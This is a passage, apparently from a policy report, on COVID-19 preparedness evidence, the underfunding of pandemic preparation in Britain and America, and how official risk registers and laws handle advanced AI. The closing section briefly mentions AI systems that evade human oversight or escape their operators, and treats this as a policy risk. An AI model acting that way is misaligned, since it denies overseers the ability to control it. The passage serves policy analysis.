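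Trust probably had some effect. People who trust officials are more likely to follow their advice, and among richer countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more people. But the 40% figure assumes that the whole association between trust and infections is causal, which is a large assumption. Distrust is more common where incomes are unequal and officials are corrupt, and either could worsen an epidemic in other ways. Some of the surveys also date from 2020 and 2021, when a successful response could itself have increased trust. Even with these influences included, most of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

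### A 2023 study with the opposite result

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, compared excess deaths in 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. To adjust for differences in age between populations, they calculated how many people would have died in each country if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the US rate for that age. They then divided each country's excess deaths by that number. A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as US rates would have produced.

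Before the age adjustment, the correlation between Index scores and excess mortality was 0.11. After it, the correlation was −0.39. Allowing for national income, each five extra points on the Index went with a ratio 0.21 lower. For two countries 20 points apart, the expected difference is

4 × 0.21 = 0.84,

or nearly half the world average ratio of 1.79. This would be a large benefit if preparedness caused it.

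The result depends on whose estimates of excess deaths are correct. The main analysis used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, but the link disappeared with two other sets of estimates.

| Source of excess-death estimates | Change in the ratio for each five extra points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| IHME | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.06 |
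| WHO | 0.07 | −0.05 to 0.12 |
| The Economist | 0.01 | −0.05 to 0.08 |

Ledesma and colleagues suggest that the WHO and the Economist relied more on reported COVID-19 deaths, which would reintroduce the undercounting. That is possible, but the IHME figures were also based on incomplete data. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the institute had death records from the pandemic for only 74 of 191 countries and territories, and filled most of the gaps with a statistical model. If the model predicted more deaths in countries with weak health systems, it would have created part of the link that the 2023 study found.

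The finding is also statistically weaker than its confidence interval suggests. Because the researchers tested 57 measures, they set a strict p-value threshold of 0.0009. The income-adjusted result for the whole Index narrowly missed it, at 0.0015. The risk environment category met the threshold, and its link was the only one that held with all three sets of death estimates. According to the GHS Index website, NTI, which co-produces the Index, took part in the study. Its involvement is a reason to seek independent confirmation, although the researchers did publish the unfavourable results.

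Bollyky and colleagues also used IHME data, so the source of the death estimates cannot explain why the 2022 and 2023 results differ. A likelier reason is that the 2022 study analyzed infections and the fatality rate among infected people separately. If better-prepared countries did slightly better on each, preparedness might show no clear link with either measure but a noticeable one with total deaths. The 2022 study also adjusted for more national characteristics, such as obesity and air pollution.

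### Newer studies of wealth and islands

In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoided modelled deaths by using only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records and an Index score. Across all 59, countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link was very weak from 2022 to 2024. When they compared rich countries only with each other, and emerging economies only with each other, the link weakened and was no longer statistically significant in most years.

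The overall link therefore came largely from the difference between the two groups. Rich countries averaged 58 points on the 2021 Index and emerging economies averaged 47. The emerging economies also had more excess deaths in the first two years. Wealth pays for laboratories and emergency plans, but also for hospitals, secure jobs and homes where people can isolate. Splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect, so the study does not rule out a modest benefit from preparedness among rich countries.

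The Index had little to do with how well islands fared. Many small island states have low scores but could keep the virus out by closing their borders. PHCC, a New Zealand public health briefing service, reports that the Index did predict outcomes for places that are not islands, and that the risk environment category was again an especially strong predictor.

The Joint External Evaluation has been less successful at predicting COVID-19 outcomes. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality*, which covers 96 countries, reports that it was of limited use for this purpose, but that countries with higher scores had lower mortality from other infectious diseases. This suggests that the inspectors do measure real capacities. Health workers use laboratories and vaccination programmes every day against familiar diseases, but the response to a new pandemic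 also depends on decisions that politicians have never had to make.

### Capacity on paper and capacity in use

The United States had the highest Index score of any country, but only the 41st lowest death ratio among the 57 high-income countries in the 2023 study. Ledesma and colleagues attribute this mismatch to differing state policies, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages from officials. A list of laboratories and plans would not have included these factors.

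The British score was also flawed because the Index's researchers relied on public information. In October 2019, outsiders could not read the Cygnus report or know that the readiness board had stopped meeting. The researchers could see that Britain had a pandemic strategy and held exercises, but not that the strategy was out of date and many lessons from the exercises had not been fully implemented.

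The two countries with the highest preparedness scores had both left known weaknesses uncorrected, so the scores are a poor guide to whether a government had heeded its warnings. These countries' high death rates do not show that correcting those weaknesses would have been useless.

### What earlier or better action could have saved

Hallett's second report, published on 20 November 2025, examines British governments' decisions during the pandemic. The UK Government (2026) acknowledged in its response that the report had exposed "a failure to respond quickly enough". When infections double every three days, a government that imposes the same restrictions a week earlier starts with about a fifth of the infections (1 ÷ 2^(7/3) ≈ 0.2) and might avoid up to 80% of the deaths in that wave.

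The true saving would almost certainly have been smaller. Many people in Britain had already begun to stay at home before the lockdown, so infections were probably growing more slowly by then. People who escaped infection in the spring could also catch the virus in the winter. Delaying infection still had value, because doctors had better treatments by winter and vaccination began in December 2020. But the estimate covers only one wave of the pandemic and leaves out the harm that restrictions cause.

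Comparing similar countries gives another rough measure. *From disease- to people-centred pandemic management* lists WHO estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 as a percentage of the deaths expected in normal years. The figure was 15.1% for the United States, 12.0% for the United Kingdom and 3.8% for Canada. If the United Kingdom had matched Canada, its excess deaths would have been lower by

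(12.0 − 3.8) ÷ 12.0 ≈ 68%,

and the same calculation for the United States gives 75%. Norway, which was also badly prepared, had no excess deaths at all on this measure. The gap between Britain and Canada shows how much better a rich country could do, but not how much of the difference came from policy. Canada is less densely populated, and its own preparations had serious faults.

*Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* compares 36 islands and finds lower excess mortality where governments kept the strictest border controls for longer. The length of the closure and income together accounted for about 58% of the variation in excess mortality. How soon governments closed their borders had no clear effect. Fewer deaths may also partly explain the longer closures, since a government that has kept the virus out has more reason to keep its borders closed than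 one that already has an epidemic. The study did not find the same strong link outside islands.

Preparation would have given the British and American governments more options, such as testing and tracing on a scale that might have made a lockdown shorter or unnecessary, though it would not have guaranteed earlier decisions. South Korea used large-scale testing and tracing, and its experience is more direct evidence for the value of preparing than any correlation between preparedness scores and deaths.

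The international studies also could not reliably detect a small benefit from better preparation, such as a 5% reduction in deaths, because they cover fewer than 200 countries, rely on disputed death counts and leave most of the variation unexplained. Preventing 5% of the 22.1 million excess deaths worldwide would have saved about 1.1 million lives.

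## Why preparedness was underfunded

American, British and international budgets before COVID-19 only partly fit the pattern of "panic and neglect" that public health specialists often use to explain weak preparation. In this pattern, spending rises after an outbreak and falls when attention fades.

### American grants after 2001

Two federal programmes support much of the preparation that American states and cities do. Health departments spend the CDC's Public Health Emergency Preparedness grants on laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency staff. ASPR's Hospital Preparedness Program helps hospitals in a region plan together for a sudden rise in patients.

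Both programmes grew out of the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, describes a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill of January 2002 that included $1.1 billion for preparedness, surveillance and hospital capacity. Laboratory spending rose only briefly afterwards.

The figures for 2020 and for the states' peak come from *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System* (Farberman, McKillop and colleagues, 2020), a report by the advocacy group Trust for America's Health. The hospital peak comes from Trust for America's Health (2023), and the other rows come from HHS's *FY2013 PHEP Funding* and GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026). All amounts are in millions of dollars, and those in 2020 prices are adjusted for US consumer price inflation.

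| Fiscal year | State and local grants | In 2020 prices | Hospital grants | In 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak (2002 for states, 2003 for hospitals) | 940 | 1,350 | 515 | 720 |
| 2013 | 584 | 650 | 332 | 370 |
| 2020 | 675 | 675 | 275.5 | 275.5 |
| 2024 | 654 | 540 | 240 | 200 |

The rows for 2013 and 2024 show money that HHS awarded, which can be a little less than Congress provided. Even so, the state grants had lost about half of their real value by 2013, and they barely changed from then until COVID-19. The hospital grants kept falling and were about 62% below their peak by 2020. One cut to these grants, of more than $100 million or 30%, became law on 17 January 2014 (Government Technology, *Hospital Preparedness Budget Cuts Could Severely Impact Emergency Response*), two months before doctors confirmed Ebola in Guinea.

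Advocates of higher spending usually measure from the peak, which makes the decline look as bad as possible. Some decline was reasonable, because in 2002 Congress paid for laboratories and equipment that states did not have to buy again every year. Hospitals, however, never had enough money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reports that their first grants totaled $135 million, when the American Hospital Association estimated that they needed more than $11 billion to prepare for an attack with a weapon of mass destruction. The association had an interest in a high estimate, but the grants covered only about 1% of it.

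Panic over outbreaks is easier to see in the emergency bills. Besides the influenza money of 2005 and 2006, Congress provided about $7.7 billion for swine flu in 2009 and $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014. Almost none of this money raised the yearly grants. A health department can buy equipment with a one-off payment, but it needs recurring money to employ an epidemiologist permanently. Farberman and colleagues report that the state public health workforce shrank by about 7% between 2016 and 2019, from 98,877 to 91,540.

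Congress could have broken the cycle with a standing reserve. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. National Health Security*, two bills to put money in an existing public health emergency fund failed in 2017 and 2018. Congress instead created a new rapid response fund for infectious disease and gave it $50 million for 2019, 0.5% of the $10 billion reserve that HHS recommended after the Crimson Contagion exercise.

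COVID-19 led to another burst of spending. One emergency law included more than $130 billion for hospitals and other health care providers, according to *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19*, which says such payments usually produce a short spike in resilience that then steadily fades. The budget line that contains the Hospital Preparedness Program received $305 million in 2025 and $307 million in 2026, according to Trust for America's Health's *Hospital Preparedness Program / Health Care Readiness and Recovery (HCRR)* (2026). KFF Health News' *White House Calls This 9/11-Era Fund 'Wasteful.'* reports that President Trump has pushed to abolish the programme.

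### British budgets and stocks

English councils pay for local public health mainly from a central government grant. Between 2015–16 and 2020–21 the government cut this grant by more than a fifth per person in real terms, according to the Health Foundation, a British charity. Most of the money goes to services such as sexual health clinics, drug treatment and children's nurses, so the cut did not directly reduce pandemic planning, but it did affect the departments whose staff knew how to trace contacts locally.

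The government's pandemic stockpile also lost almost 40% of its value in six years, according to a Guardian calculation from official accounts in April 2020. The total included drugs, and a lower valuation does not prove that there were fewer masks. The evidence is stronger that the stockpile had the wrong contents. In June 2019 the government's advisers on respiratory viruses recommended adding gowns, but officials had not bought any when COVID-19 arrived.

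Spending on research that could start at once in a pandemic was very small. Hallett found that between 2009 and January 2020 the government committed about £3.8 million to nine "sleeping" research contracts, or roughly £380,000 a year. The institute that funds health research for the department spends more than £1 billion a year, so these contracts took about

£380,000 ÷ £1 billion ≈ 0.04%

of its budget. A treasury could have multiplied this sum by ten without noticing.

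### Aid before and after Ebola

Rich countries' aid for pandemic preparedness in poorer ones never exceeded 1% of all health aid, according to the Council on Foreign Relations task force. In 2019, five years after the Ebola emergency began, this aid totaled $374 million. The task force therefore argues that funding stayed low out of complacency instead of rising and falling with each crisis.

During the Ebola epidemic, the United States promised more than $1 billion over five years to help poorer countries detect and control outbreaks. By 2020, its budget requests for this aid had fallen back to their level before 2014. General support for health systems, which pays for some of the clinics and staff that would detect a new disease, also fell from 22% of health aid in 2003 to 14%.

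### Expected losses of $500 billion a year

Preparedness was underfunded only if more spending would have been worth its cost. The best-known estimate of what was at stake comes from *Pandemic risk* (2018), by Fan, Jamison and former US Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers.

They borrowed a method from insurers, who multiply the loss from each possible disaster by its probability and add up the results. For the probabilities, they used the record of influenza pandemics since the 1700s and a commercial model that gave a pandemic on the scale of 1918 a yearly chance of 0.5 to 1%. They measured severity in extra deaths per 10,000 people. Averaged over all years, including the many without a pandemic, severe pandemics contributed 0.93 such deaths and moderate ones 0.05. For a world population of 7.35 billion in 2015, this gives

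7.35 billion × (0.93 + 0.05) ÷ 10,000 ≈ 720,000

expected deaths a year. About 95% of the total comes from rare, severe events. In their formula, the probability of a pandemic falls slowly as severity rises. Among very severe pandemics, one that kills twice as many people is still about 40% as likely (2^(−4/3) ≈ 0.4).

Fan and colleagues then put a monetary value on the deaths, using studies of how much people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. With lost income included, the expected loss came to about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of world income. Earlier studies had counted only the lost income, about $80 billion.

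On the other side of the comparison is the $4.5 billion a year in extra spending that the US National Academy of Medicine's commission proposed in 2016. Dividing one figure by the other gives

$500 billion ÷ $4.5 billion ≈ 111,

but this is not a return of 111 dollars for each dollar spent, because no programme could prevent every pandemic death. It is more useful to ask how much of the loss the programme would have to prevent to pay for itself:

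$4.5 billion ÷ $500 billion = 0.9%.

For a finance ministry that counts only lost income, the threshold is

$4.5 billion ÷ $80 billion ≈ 5.6%.

Both thresholds are low, and the case for the spending holds even if the assumptions are badly wrong. If severe pandemics were five times rarer than Fan and colleagues assumed, the spending would still need to prevent only about 5% of the full loss to pay for itself. The main uncertainty is whether it would have worked. Nobody has measured how many deaths better laboratories and surveillance prevent in a pandemic, and international comparisons have not settled the question.

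The two figures also cover different things. The loss estimate covers only influenza, not coronaviruses. The proposed spending was mostly for research and for basic capacities in poorer countries, not for masks and hospital beds in rich ones, so a British or American government could not use that figure to decide how much to spend at home.

COVID-19 suggests that the estimate of lost income was too low. The pandemic cost the world more than $10 trillion, or over 125 years of expected losses at $80 billion a year. The estimate could still be correct if a disaster this expensive comes less than once a century, but Fan and colleagues had expected most of the damage to come from pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19.

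### Voters and elections

Governments did not act on the strong case for spending on preparedness. One plausible explanation from political science is that voters give politicians little credit for preventing disasters.

The best evidence comes from Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), which compared American counties in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 to see whether federal disaster spending changed the vote for the president's party. Relief spending won votes, but spending on preparation had no detectable effect, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

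The study covers disasters such as floods and storms, and pandemics may be different. The government also spent much less on preparation than on relief, which makes any effect on votes harder to detect. But the bias is probably at least as strong for a pandemic, because people can see a flood wall, while few voters know whether their state has a good public health laboratory.

Election timing also discourages spending on preparedness. At the British estimate of a 3% chance per year, a four-year term has an 89% chance of passing without an influenza pandemic, which would leave a minister who prepared well with nothing to show for it. Some spending does bring benefits within a term, since a trained contact tracer protects the country in the same year that the government pays the salary. Short terms are a bigger obstacle to projects such as vaccine factories, which take years to build.

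Such incentives make neglect more likely but not inevitable. George W. Bush asked for $7.1 billion for pandemic preparedness in 2005, in his second term, when he could not run again. Congress provided most of it, even though many of its members faced an election the next year. Voters had seen television pictures of bird flu and of flooded New Orleans, which made the danger visible before it reached them.

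### Shared benefits and divided responsibility

When a country stops an outbreak early, every other country benefits, so each has a reason to let others pay. A laboratory in Guinea, for example, protects both Germany and France, and neither can exclude the other from the benefit. This probably helps explain why aid for preparedness stayed low.

It is a poor explanation for low spending at home. Fan and colleagues estimate that high-income countries face expected losses of a little over 0.3% of their income each year. For the United States, with a national income of about $18 trillion in 2015, that is

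0.003 × $18 trillion = $54 billion.

The state and hospital grants totaled about $950 million in 2020. Reducing America's own expected losses by 2% would have more than justified that spending, even if no other country benefited.

Divided responsibility better explains the underfunding. Oliver Letwin, the Cabinet Office minister who oversaw resilience for much of David Cameron's government, told Hallett's inquiry that one person should have had sole responsibility for planning for pandemics and other threats, The London Economic reported. A health secretary who moves money from hospitals to pandemic planning loses something patients want now, while the savings from an avoided shutdown go mostly to the Treasury and businesses.

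This also makes spending hard to defend, as the American grants show. HHS has drawn up 15 capabilities for public health departments and four for health care, such as large-scale testing for new pathogens. In February 2026 GAO reported that HHS does not collect or analyse information on whether states and cities have these capabilities. The two agencies that run the grants also have no formal way to coordinate them. A member of Congress who asks what another $100 million would buy will struggle to get an answer, and without measurable results the grants are easy to cut.

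### False alarms in 1976 and 2009

Acting on a warning can also hurt politicians. In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a swine influenza virus that scientists thought was related to the 1918 pandemic virus. President Gerald Ford, on the advice of CDC director David Sencer, announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million. Health workers began vaccinating people in October and reached about 45 million.

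The virus never spread beyond the army base. In December officials stopped the programme because some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Later studies put the risk at about one extra case per 100,000 people, or

45 million ÷ 100,000 = 450

cases. Sencer lost his post a few weeks later. Given what he knew in February, preparing a vaccine was sensible. His mistake was to commit the government to mass vaccination at the same time, instead of making the vaccine, storing it and waiting to see whether the virus spread.

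Governments faced a different complaint in 2009, when swine flu did cause a pandemic, but a mild one. Britain spent about £1.2 billion on its response and recorded 457 deaths. France ordered 94 million vaccine doses but vaccinated fewer than one in ten of its people. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear.

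It is harder to show that such criticism reduced later preparation. The most suggestive case is France, whose government held about a billion surgical masks around 2010 and little more than 100 million when COVID-19 arrived. But French officials had also decided that hospitals and other employers should keep their own masks, and they were looking for savings. In Britain, Deirdre Hine's official review judged the 2009 response proportionate and effective. False alarms may make people less receptive to later warnings, but the American one in 1976 did not stop Congress from funding influenza preparations in 2005 and 2009, when new dangers were in the news.

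### Osborne, the Treasury and austerity

Britain had a more specific reason to limit spending. After the 2008 financial crisis, Cameron's government cut public spending to reduce the deficit, a policy its critics called austerity. His chancellor, George Osborne, gave evidence to Hallett's inquiry on 20 June 2023.

Osborne agreed that the Treasury had made no plan for keeping people at home for months, though BBC News (2023) reported that it had done some work on the effects of influenza. PoliticsHome quotes him as explaining that "no-one said" to the Treasury that there was such a risk. This is hard to accept for pandemics in general, since influenza was at the top of the government's own risk register and he sat on the National Security Council. It is more convincing for lockdowns, since no official had suggested that the Treasury estimate their cost.

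The Institute for Government's *George Osborne's Treasury could have done more to prepare for the pandemic* argues that the Treasury could have foreseen the economic damage without foreseeing a lockdown. A 2010 study had found that a severe influenza pandemic could reduce national output by 29.5% in one quarter, as workers stayed away and customers stopped spending. The fall during COVID-19 was 21%. Since figures for a large economic shock were available, economists could have prepared ways to support wages without knowing what would cause one.

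The Independent reported that Osborne accepted, with hindsight, that the Treasury should have had a plan. He doubted that a plan would have produced a better furlough scheme, under which the government paid most of the wages of people who could not work. His doubt is reasonable for furlough, which officials designed within days and which reached millions of workers. But a plan could have helped officials support the groups that the emergency schemes missed and check for fraud.

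Osborne also rejected the charge that austerity had depleted health and social care, BBC News reported. He argued that lower deficits had given the country "fiscal space", or room to borrow in an emergency. The government's deficit did fall from about 10% of national output in 2009–10 to about 2% before the pandemic, and in 2020 it borrowed heavily without difficulty. The trade union body TUC pointed out that Osborne had borrowed £200 billion more than his 2010 budget expected, and blamed austerity for weak growth and low tax revenue.

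The American experience is a stronger objection. The United States entered the pandemic with a deficit about twice as large relative to its economy, yet it also borrowed trillions of dollars at low interest rates. Fiscal restraint may have been prudent, but a rich country did not need it to borrow in 2020.

Borrowing money in March 2020 could not produce trained nurses by April. Hallett found that health and social care ran close to or beyond capacity even in normal times. Emma Norris of the Institute for Government writes in *Four things we learned last week in the Covid Inquiry* that the institute's research contradicted Osborne and Cameron's claim that austerity had left Britain better prepared. Austerity therefore helps explain why hospitals and councils had so little spare capacity, but not why the pandemic plans were written for the wrong disease.

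### Too little money or the wrong purchases

Governments did spend on preparation, and some of the totals were large. The Trump administration asked for $13.6 billion for health security programmes in 2019, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Proposed FY2019 federal budget cuts health security funding by 4%* (2018). The total covers national security and defence programmes as well as public health. The state and local grants took up $660 million of that year's request, as Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Cooperative Agreement (CDC)* (2018) records, which is

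$660 million ÷ $13.6 billion ≈ 5%.

These budgets reserved money for influenza. The 2019 renewal of the American preparedness law authorized $250 million a year for pandemic influenza, according to Inside Government Contracts' *PAHPAI Reauthorizes Key Biodefense Initiatives and Provides Opportunities for Industry Partners* (2019). Britain spent £424 million on Tamiflu between 2006 and 2013, more than a hundred times what it committed to its standby research contracts. In 2014 independent reviewers found that even against influenza, the drug shortened symptoms by less than a day, and they found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

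This spending followed expert advice. Fan and colleagues concluded in 2018 that preparations should focus most strongly on influenza, because it was likely to cause most pandemic deaths. A government that had accepted their estimate and doubled its budget might just have bought more antivirals. Cameron told the inquiry that it had been a mistake to concentrate on influenza instead of preparing for a range of pandemics.

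Some of the missing preparation would also have cost very little. For example, British officials never finished the briefing paper on South Korea. Mass testing and tracing would have been expensive, but British officials had not planned such a system, so ministers had no proposal to reject as too expensive. Lack of money more clearly explains the American mask shortage, because the stockpile's limited budget went first to other supplies.

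Ministers can fairly reply that they face many dangers with equal claims on the budget. Hallett accepts that only elected politicians can weigh these claims, but argues that COVID-19 cost vastly more than preparing for it would have. That comparison relies on hindsight, because ministers in 2015 could not know that a pandemic would come within five years. They could only compare expected losses, and Fan and colleagues note that the expected pandemic toll of 720,000 deaths a year is about the same as the toll from other major infectious diseases. Those diseases are certain to kill people every year, so a health minister in a poor country can hardly be blamed for putting malaria first.

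The argument is weaker for the British and American governments. British officials had ranked pandemic influenza above every other civil emergency since 2005, so the government itself did not consider the competing claims equal. The cheapest remedies required a few officials' time and little money that could have gone to hospitals or schools, but the British government moved those officials to Brexit planning.

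## What the pandemic case suggests about official AI warnings

From 2005 until COVID-19, British officials ranked pandemic influenza above every other civil emergency. They now class advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a chronic risk, a long-term danger that builds up gradually. They leave chronic risks out of the list they score for likelihood and impact, so AI has no ranking.

Governments link AI to harms ranging from fraud, which is already common, to loss of control, which remains largely a forecast. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it.

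### Advanced AI in registers and threat assessments

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* scores acute risks, which are sudden events that may need an emergency response. It mentions AI only in a short passage on chronic risks, where the two examples of harm are more disinformation and, if the country handles the technology badly, a less competitive economy. The public register had last included chronic risks in 2020. Officials then moved them to a separate process because they expected to deal with them through policy changes rather than the emergency services.

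That process led to the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 risks in seven themes. The entry on AI lists biased decisions, fraud, child abuse images, lost jobs and cyberattacks, and a diagram adds the design of biological weapons. The government also wrote that AI might advance faster than safety measures, but did not discuss loss of control in the entry. It gave no probabilities for any of the risks, arguing that the usual scores work less well for lasting dangers that affect whole systems.

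The July 2026 edition of the register added seven risks, including interference in elections and several kinds of cyberattack (Defence Online, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes one of these risks, in which malicious software cuts a water company off from its control systems and recovery takes several months. Officials say AI makes such attacks faster and easier to launch, but they do not treat it as a separate emergency.

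The latest annual threat assessment by the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) has about a page on AI, most of it about military uses, computer chips and competition with China. One sentence says it is essential that "humans maintain control of the machines", and another passage warns that the risks of AI autonomy need careful engineering before anyone deploys such systems widely. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) noted that the assessment left out disinformation, one of the two AI harms the British register gave as examples.

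The assessment concentrates on threats in the coming year, which leaves little room for threats that develop more slowly. Its table of contents no longer has a global health heading, under which the 2019 pandemic warning appeared.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest equivalent to the reports of international health panels. Independent experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviewed the research on general-purpose AI, systems that can do many kinds of task. More than 30 countries support the project, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*. The article picks out deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks as the main concerns. The experts also considered loss of control over AI and reported wide disagreement about how likely it is. Their task was to describe the evidence, so they did not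 recommend policies.

| Document | AI harms named | Score for AI | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK risk register, 2025 | Disinformation; a less competitive economy | None | None specific to AI |
| UK chronic risks analysis, 2025 | Bias, fraud, cyberattacks, lost jobs, help with biological weapons | None | None |
| UK risk register, 2026 | Faster and easier cyberattacks | None for AI; cyberattacks have scores | Departments must show how AI worsens the acute risks they are responsible for |
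| US threat assessment, 2026 | Rivals' military and economic gains; loss of human control | None | None; the law requires only the assessment |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Deepfakes, biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | None | None |

Official AI warnings, like the American pandemic warning of 2019, contain no figure that a budget committee could weigh against other dangers. British officials published figures for influenza but have published none for AI.

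### Responsibility for a loss of control

British officials have described the danger in stronger terms outside the register. In a House of Lords exchange in January 2026 recorded by Westminster Brief, a peer quoted the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, on future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He also quoted the government's own AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, on a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Researchers at the House of Lords Library are more cautious, writing that experts have identified theoretical routes to such an outcome but that its likelihood and impact are uncertain.

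The following month a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) replied that officials already treated AI as a chronic risk, and pointed to the science department's separate AI risk register, which covers such scenarios. The next register, published that July, still had no scored entry for them.

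A second question was about who coordinates preparations across government. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that many experts took the possibility seriously. He described the institute's research and a fund of up to £27 million for studying how to make AI systems behave as intended, but named no committee, plan or lead official. In another answer, he said the government was preparing for emerging risks, including very rapid progress.

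The fund is about seven times the £3.8 million the government committed to standby pandemic research between 2009 and January 2020, although several partners contribute to it. The government is therefore paying for prevention research earlier than it did for pandemics. But a research grant does not establish who would order a company to shut down a system, or who would warn hospitals and banks. This gap resembles the one after Exercise Alice, when the health department never assigned the resulting actions to anyone.

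Responsibility for AI has become somewhat clearer since then. By September 2026 Narayan attended Cabinet as minister for AI, with posts in both the Cabinet Office and the business and science department. Someone senior can now answer for AI, but the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board also had leaders in two departments and still fell behind schedule.

### Laws and promises by late 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in giving officials legal powers. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, evaluating models itself, ordering companies to withdraw them, and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The International Health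 Regulations, by contrast, have no penalties.

In the United States, most of the binding rules come from the states. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large AI developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. These incidents include a loss of control of an AI model that injures or kills someone. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. The federal government has tried to discourage state regulation, and the White House's September 2026 accord with leading AI companies is voluntary.

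Britain has no bill on frontier AI, the most capable models. Narayan said ministers would legislate where evidence showed serious gaps. The government told the Lords that existing regulators would use the AI Security Institute's findings. The institute has tested many leading models before release, but it relies on the companies' cooperation and cannot block a release.

These measures are recent, so there is little evidence on how well they work. As with the G7's promises on pandemics, much depends on whether anyone monitors compliance, because companies can publish a safety procedure without following it. The European and Californian laws at least give officials a way to check whether companies follow their procedures.

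### The British inquiry's five flaws

Hallett's criticisms of pandemic planning are a useful test of the AI documents because she was criticizing the same system of registers. Pandemics and AI differ enough that only some of her criticisms apply to AI.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers policymakers five possible futures, so reliance on a single scenario is not the problem with AI. In the mildest, progress slows and causes less disruption than people expected; in the most extreme, it speeds up and brings strong growth, mass job losses and "severe risks", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). But the scenarios are for testing policies, and the office says they are not a statement of policy. Unlike the influenza entry, they do not give a local planner a number of casualties, a duration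 or a list of services that would fail.

The public register has no such scenario for AI. Officials treat cyberattacks as sudden events and AI as a gradual change, so neither category covers an AI system that escapes its operators and does serious damage within days. COVID-19 likewise fit neither of the two disease entries. The science department's own register may cover such an AI disaster, but local responders plan from the national one.

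Her complaint that officials planned for the effects of a disaster instead of preventing it applies strongly to the register. The UK government prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as injuries and failed services. This is sensible for some AI harms. A hospital that loses its water supply to malicious software needs tankers whether a person or an AI system wrote the software. The approach is less adequate when the cause continues to act, because engineers would have to keep restoring a network until someone stopped the system attacking it. Officials defended the influenza plan in the same way in the 2025 register, writing that it would overlap considerably with plans for other respiratory diseases, but in 2020 the overlap did not include mass testing and tracing.

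Outside the register, the criticism is much weaker. The AI Security Institute, the European rules and the research fund are all attempts at prevention.

Officials have learned from the inquiry about the links between one danger and another. The chronic risks analysis connects AI to organised crime, fraud, terrorism with biological weapons and the power of large technology companies. The new duty on departments should bring those links into the scored assessments. The UK government also counts eight linked scenarios among the 95 entries in the 2026 register. But there is no published estimate of how much AI raises a particular risk, so a reader cannot tell whether the chance of an attack on a water company has risen by a tenth or doubled.

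Official AI warnings also give long-term vulnerability more attention than pandemic warnings did before COVID-19. The UK government considered how biased systems could harm people who are already disadvantaged, and noted that two companies controlled 70% to 90% of Britain's cloud computing market in 2023. A fault or attack at either company could affect much of the country. The AI section of the American assessment contains nothing comparable.

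The flaw that recurs most clearly is that assessments are not connected to the means to respond. The UK government cautions that the remedies it lists for each chronic risk are examples and may not be current policy. Nobody has to respond to the assessment that American intelligence analysts are required to write. The international experts leave the choice of policy to governments. These documents don't specify which office should have which capability ready by what date, whereas the American influenza plan of 2006 at least set deadlines.

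The British government is consulting on a review of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the framework for responding to crises, according to its latest resilience update (UK government, 2026). Ministers could use the review to say how the act would work in an emergency caused by AI.

Slow revision is a further problem. Ministers promised another chronic risks analysis before the end of the present Parliament, which can last until the summer of 2029, four years after the first one. In the AI entry, officials wrote that the computing power used to train models doubles every three to four months. At four months, four years would bring

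2^(48/4) = 2¹² ≈ 4,100

times as much. Other estimates of the doubling time are closer to six months, which gives 2⁸ = 256. More computing power does not make a model more dangerous in the same proportion, but either figure suggests that the description could be badly out of date before officials replace it. Influenza changed far less during the nine years in which the 2011 strategy went unrevised.

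### The case for comparing AI with pandemics

The best-known comparison comes from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which in May 2023 published a one-sentence call for governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, repeated the comparison that October, but added that experts disagreed and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it.

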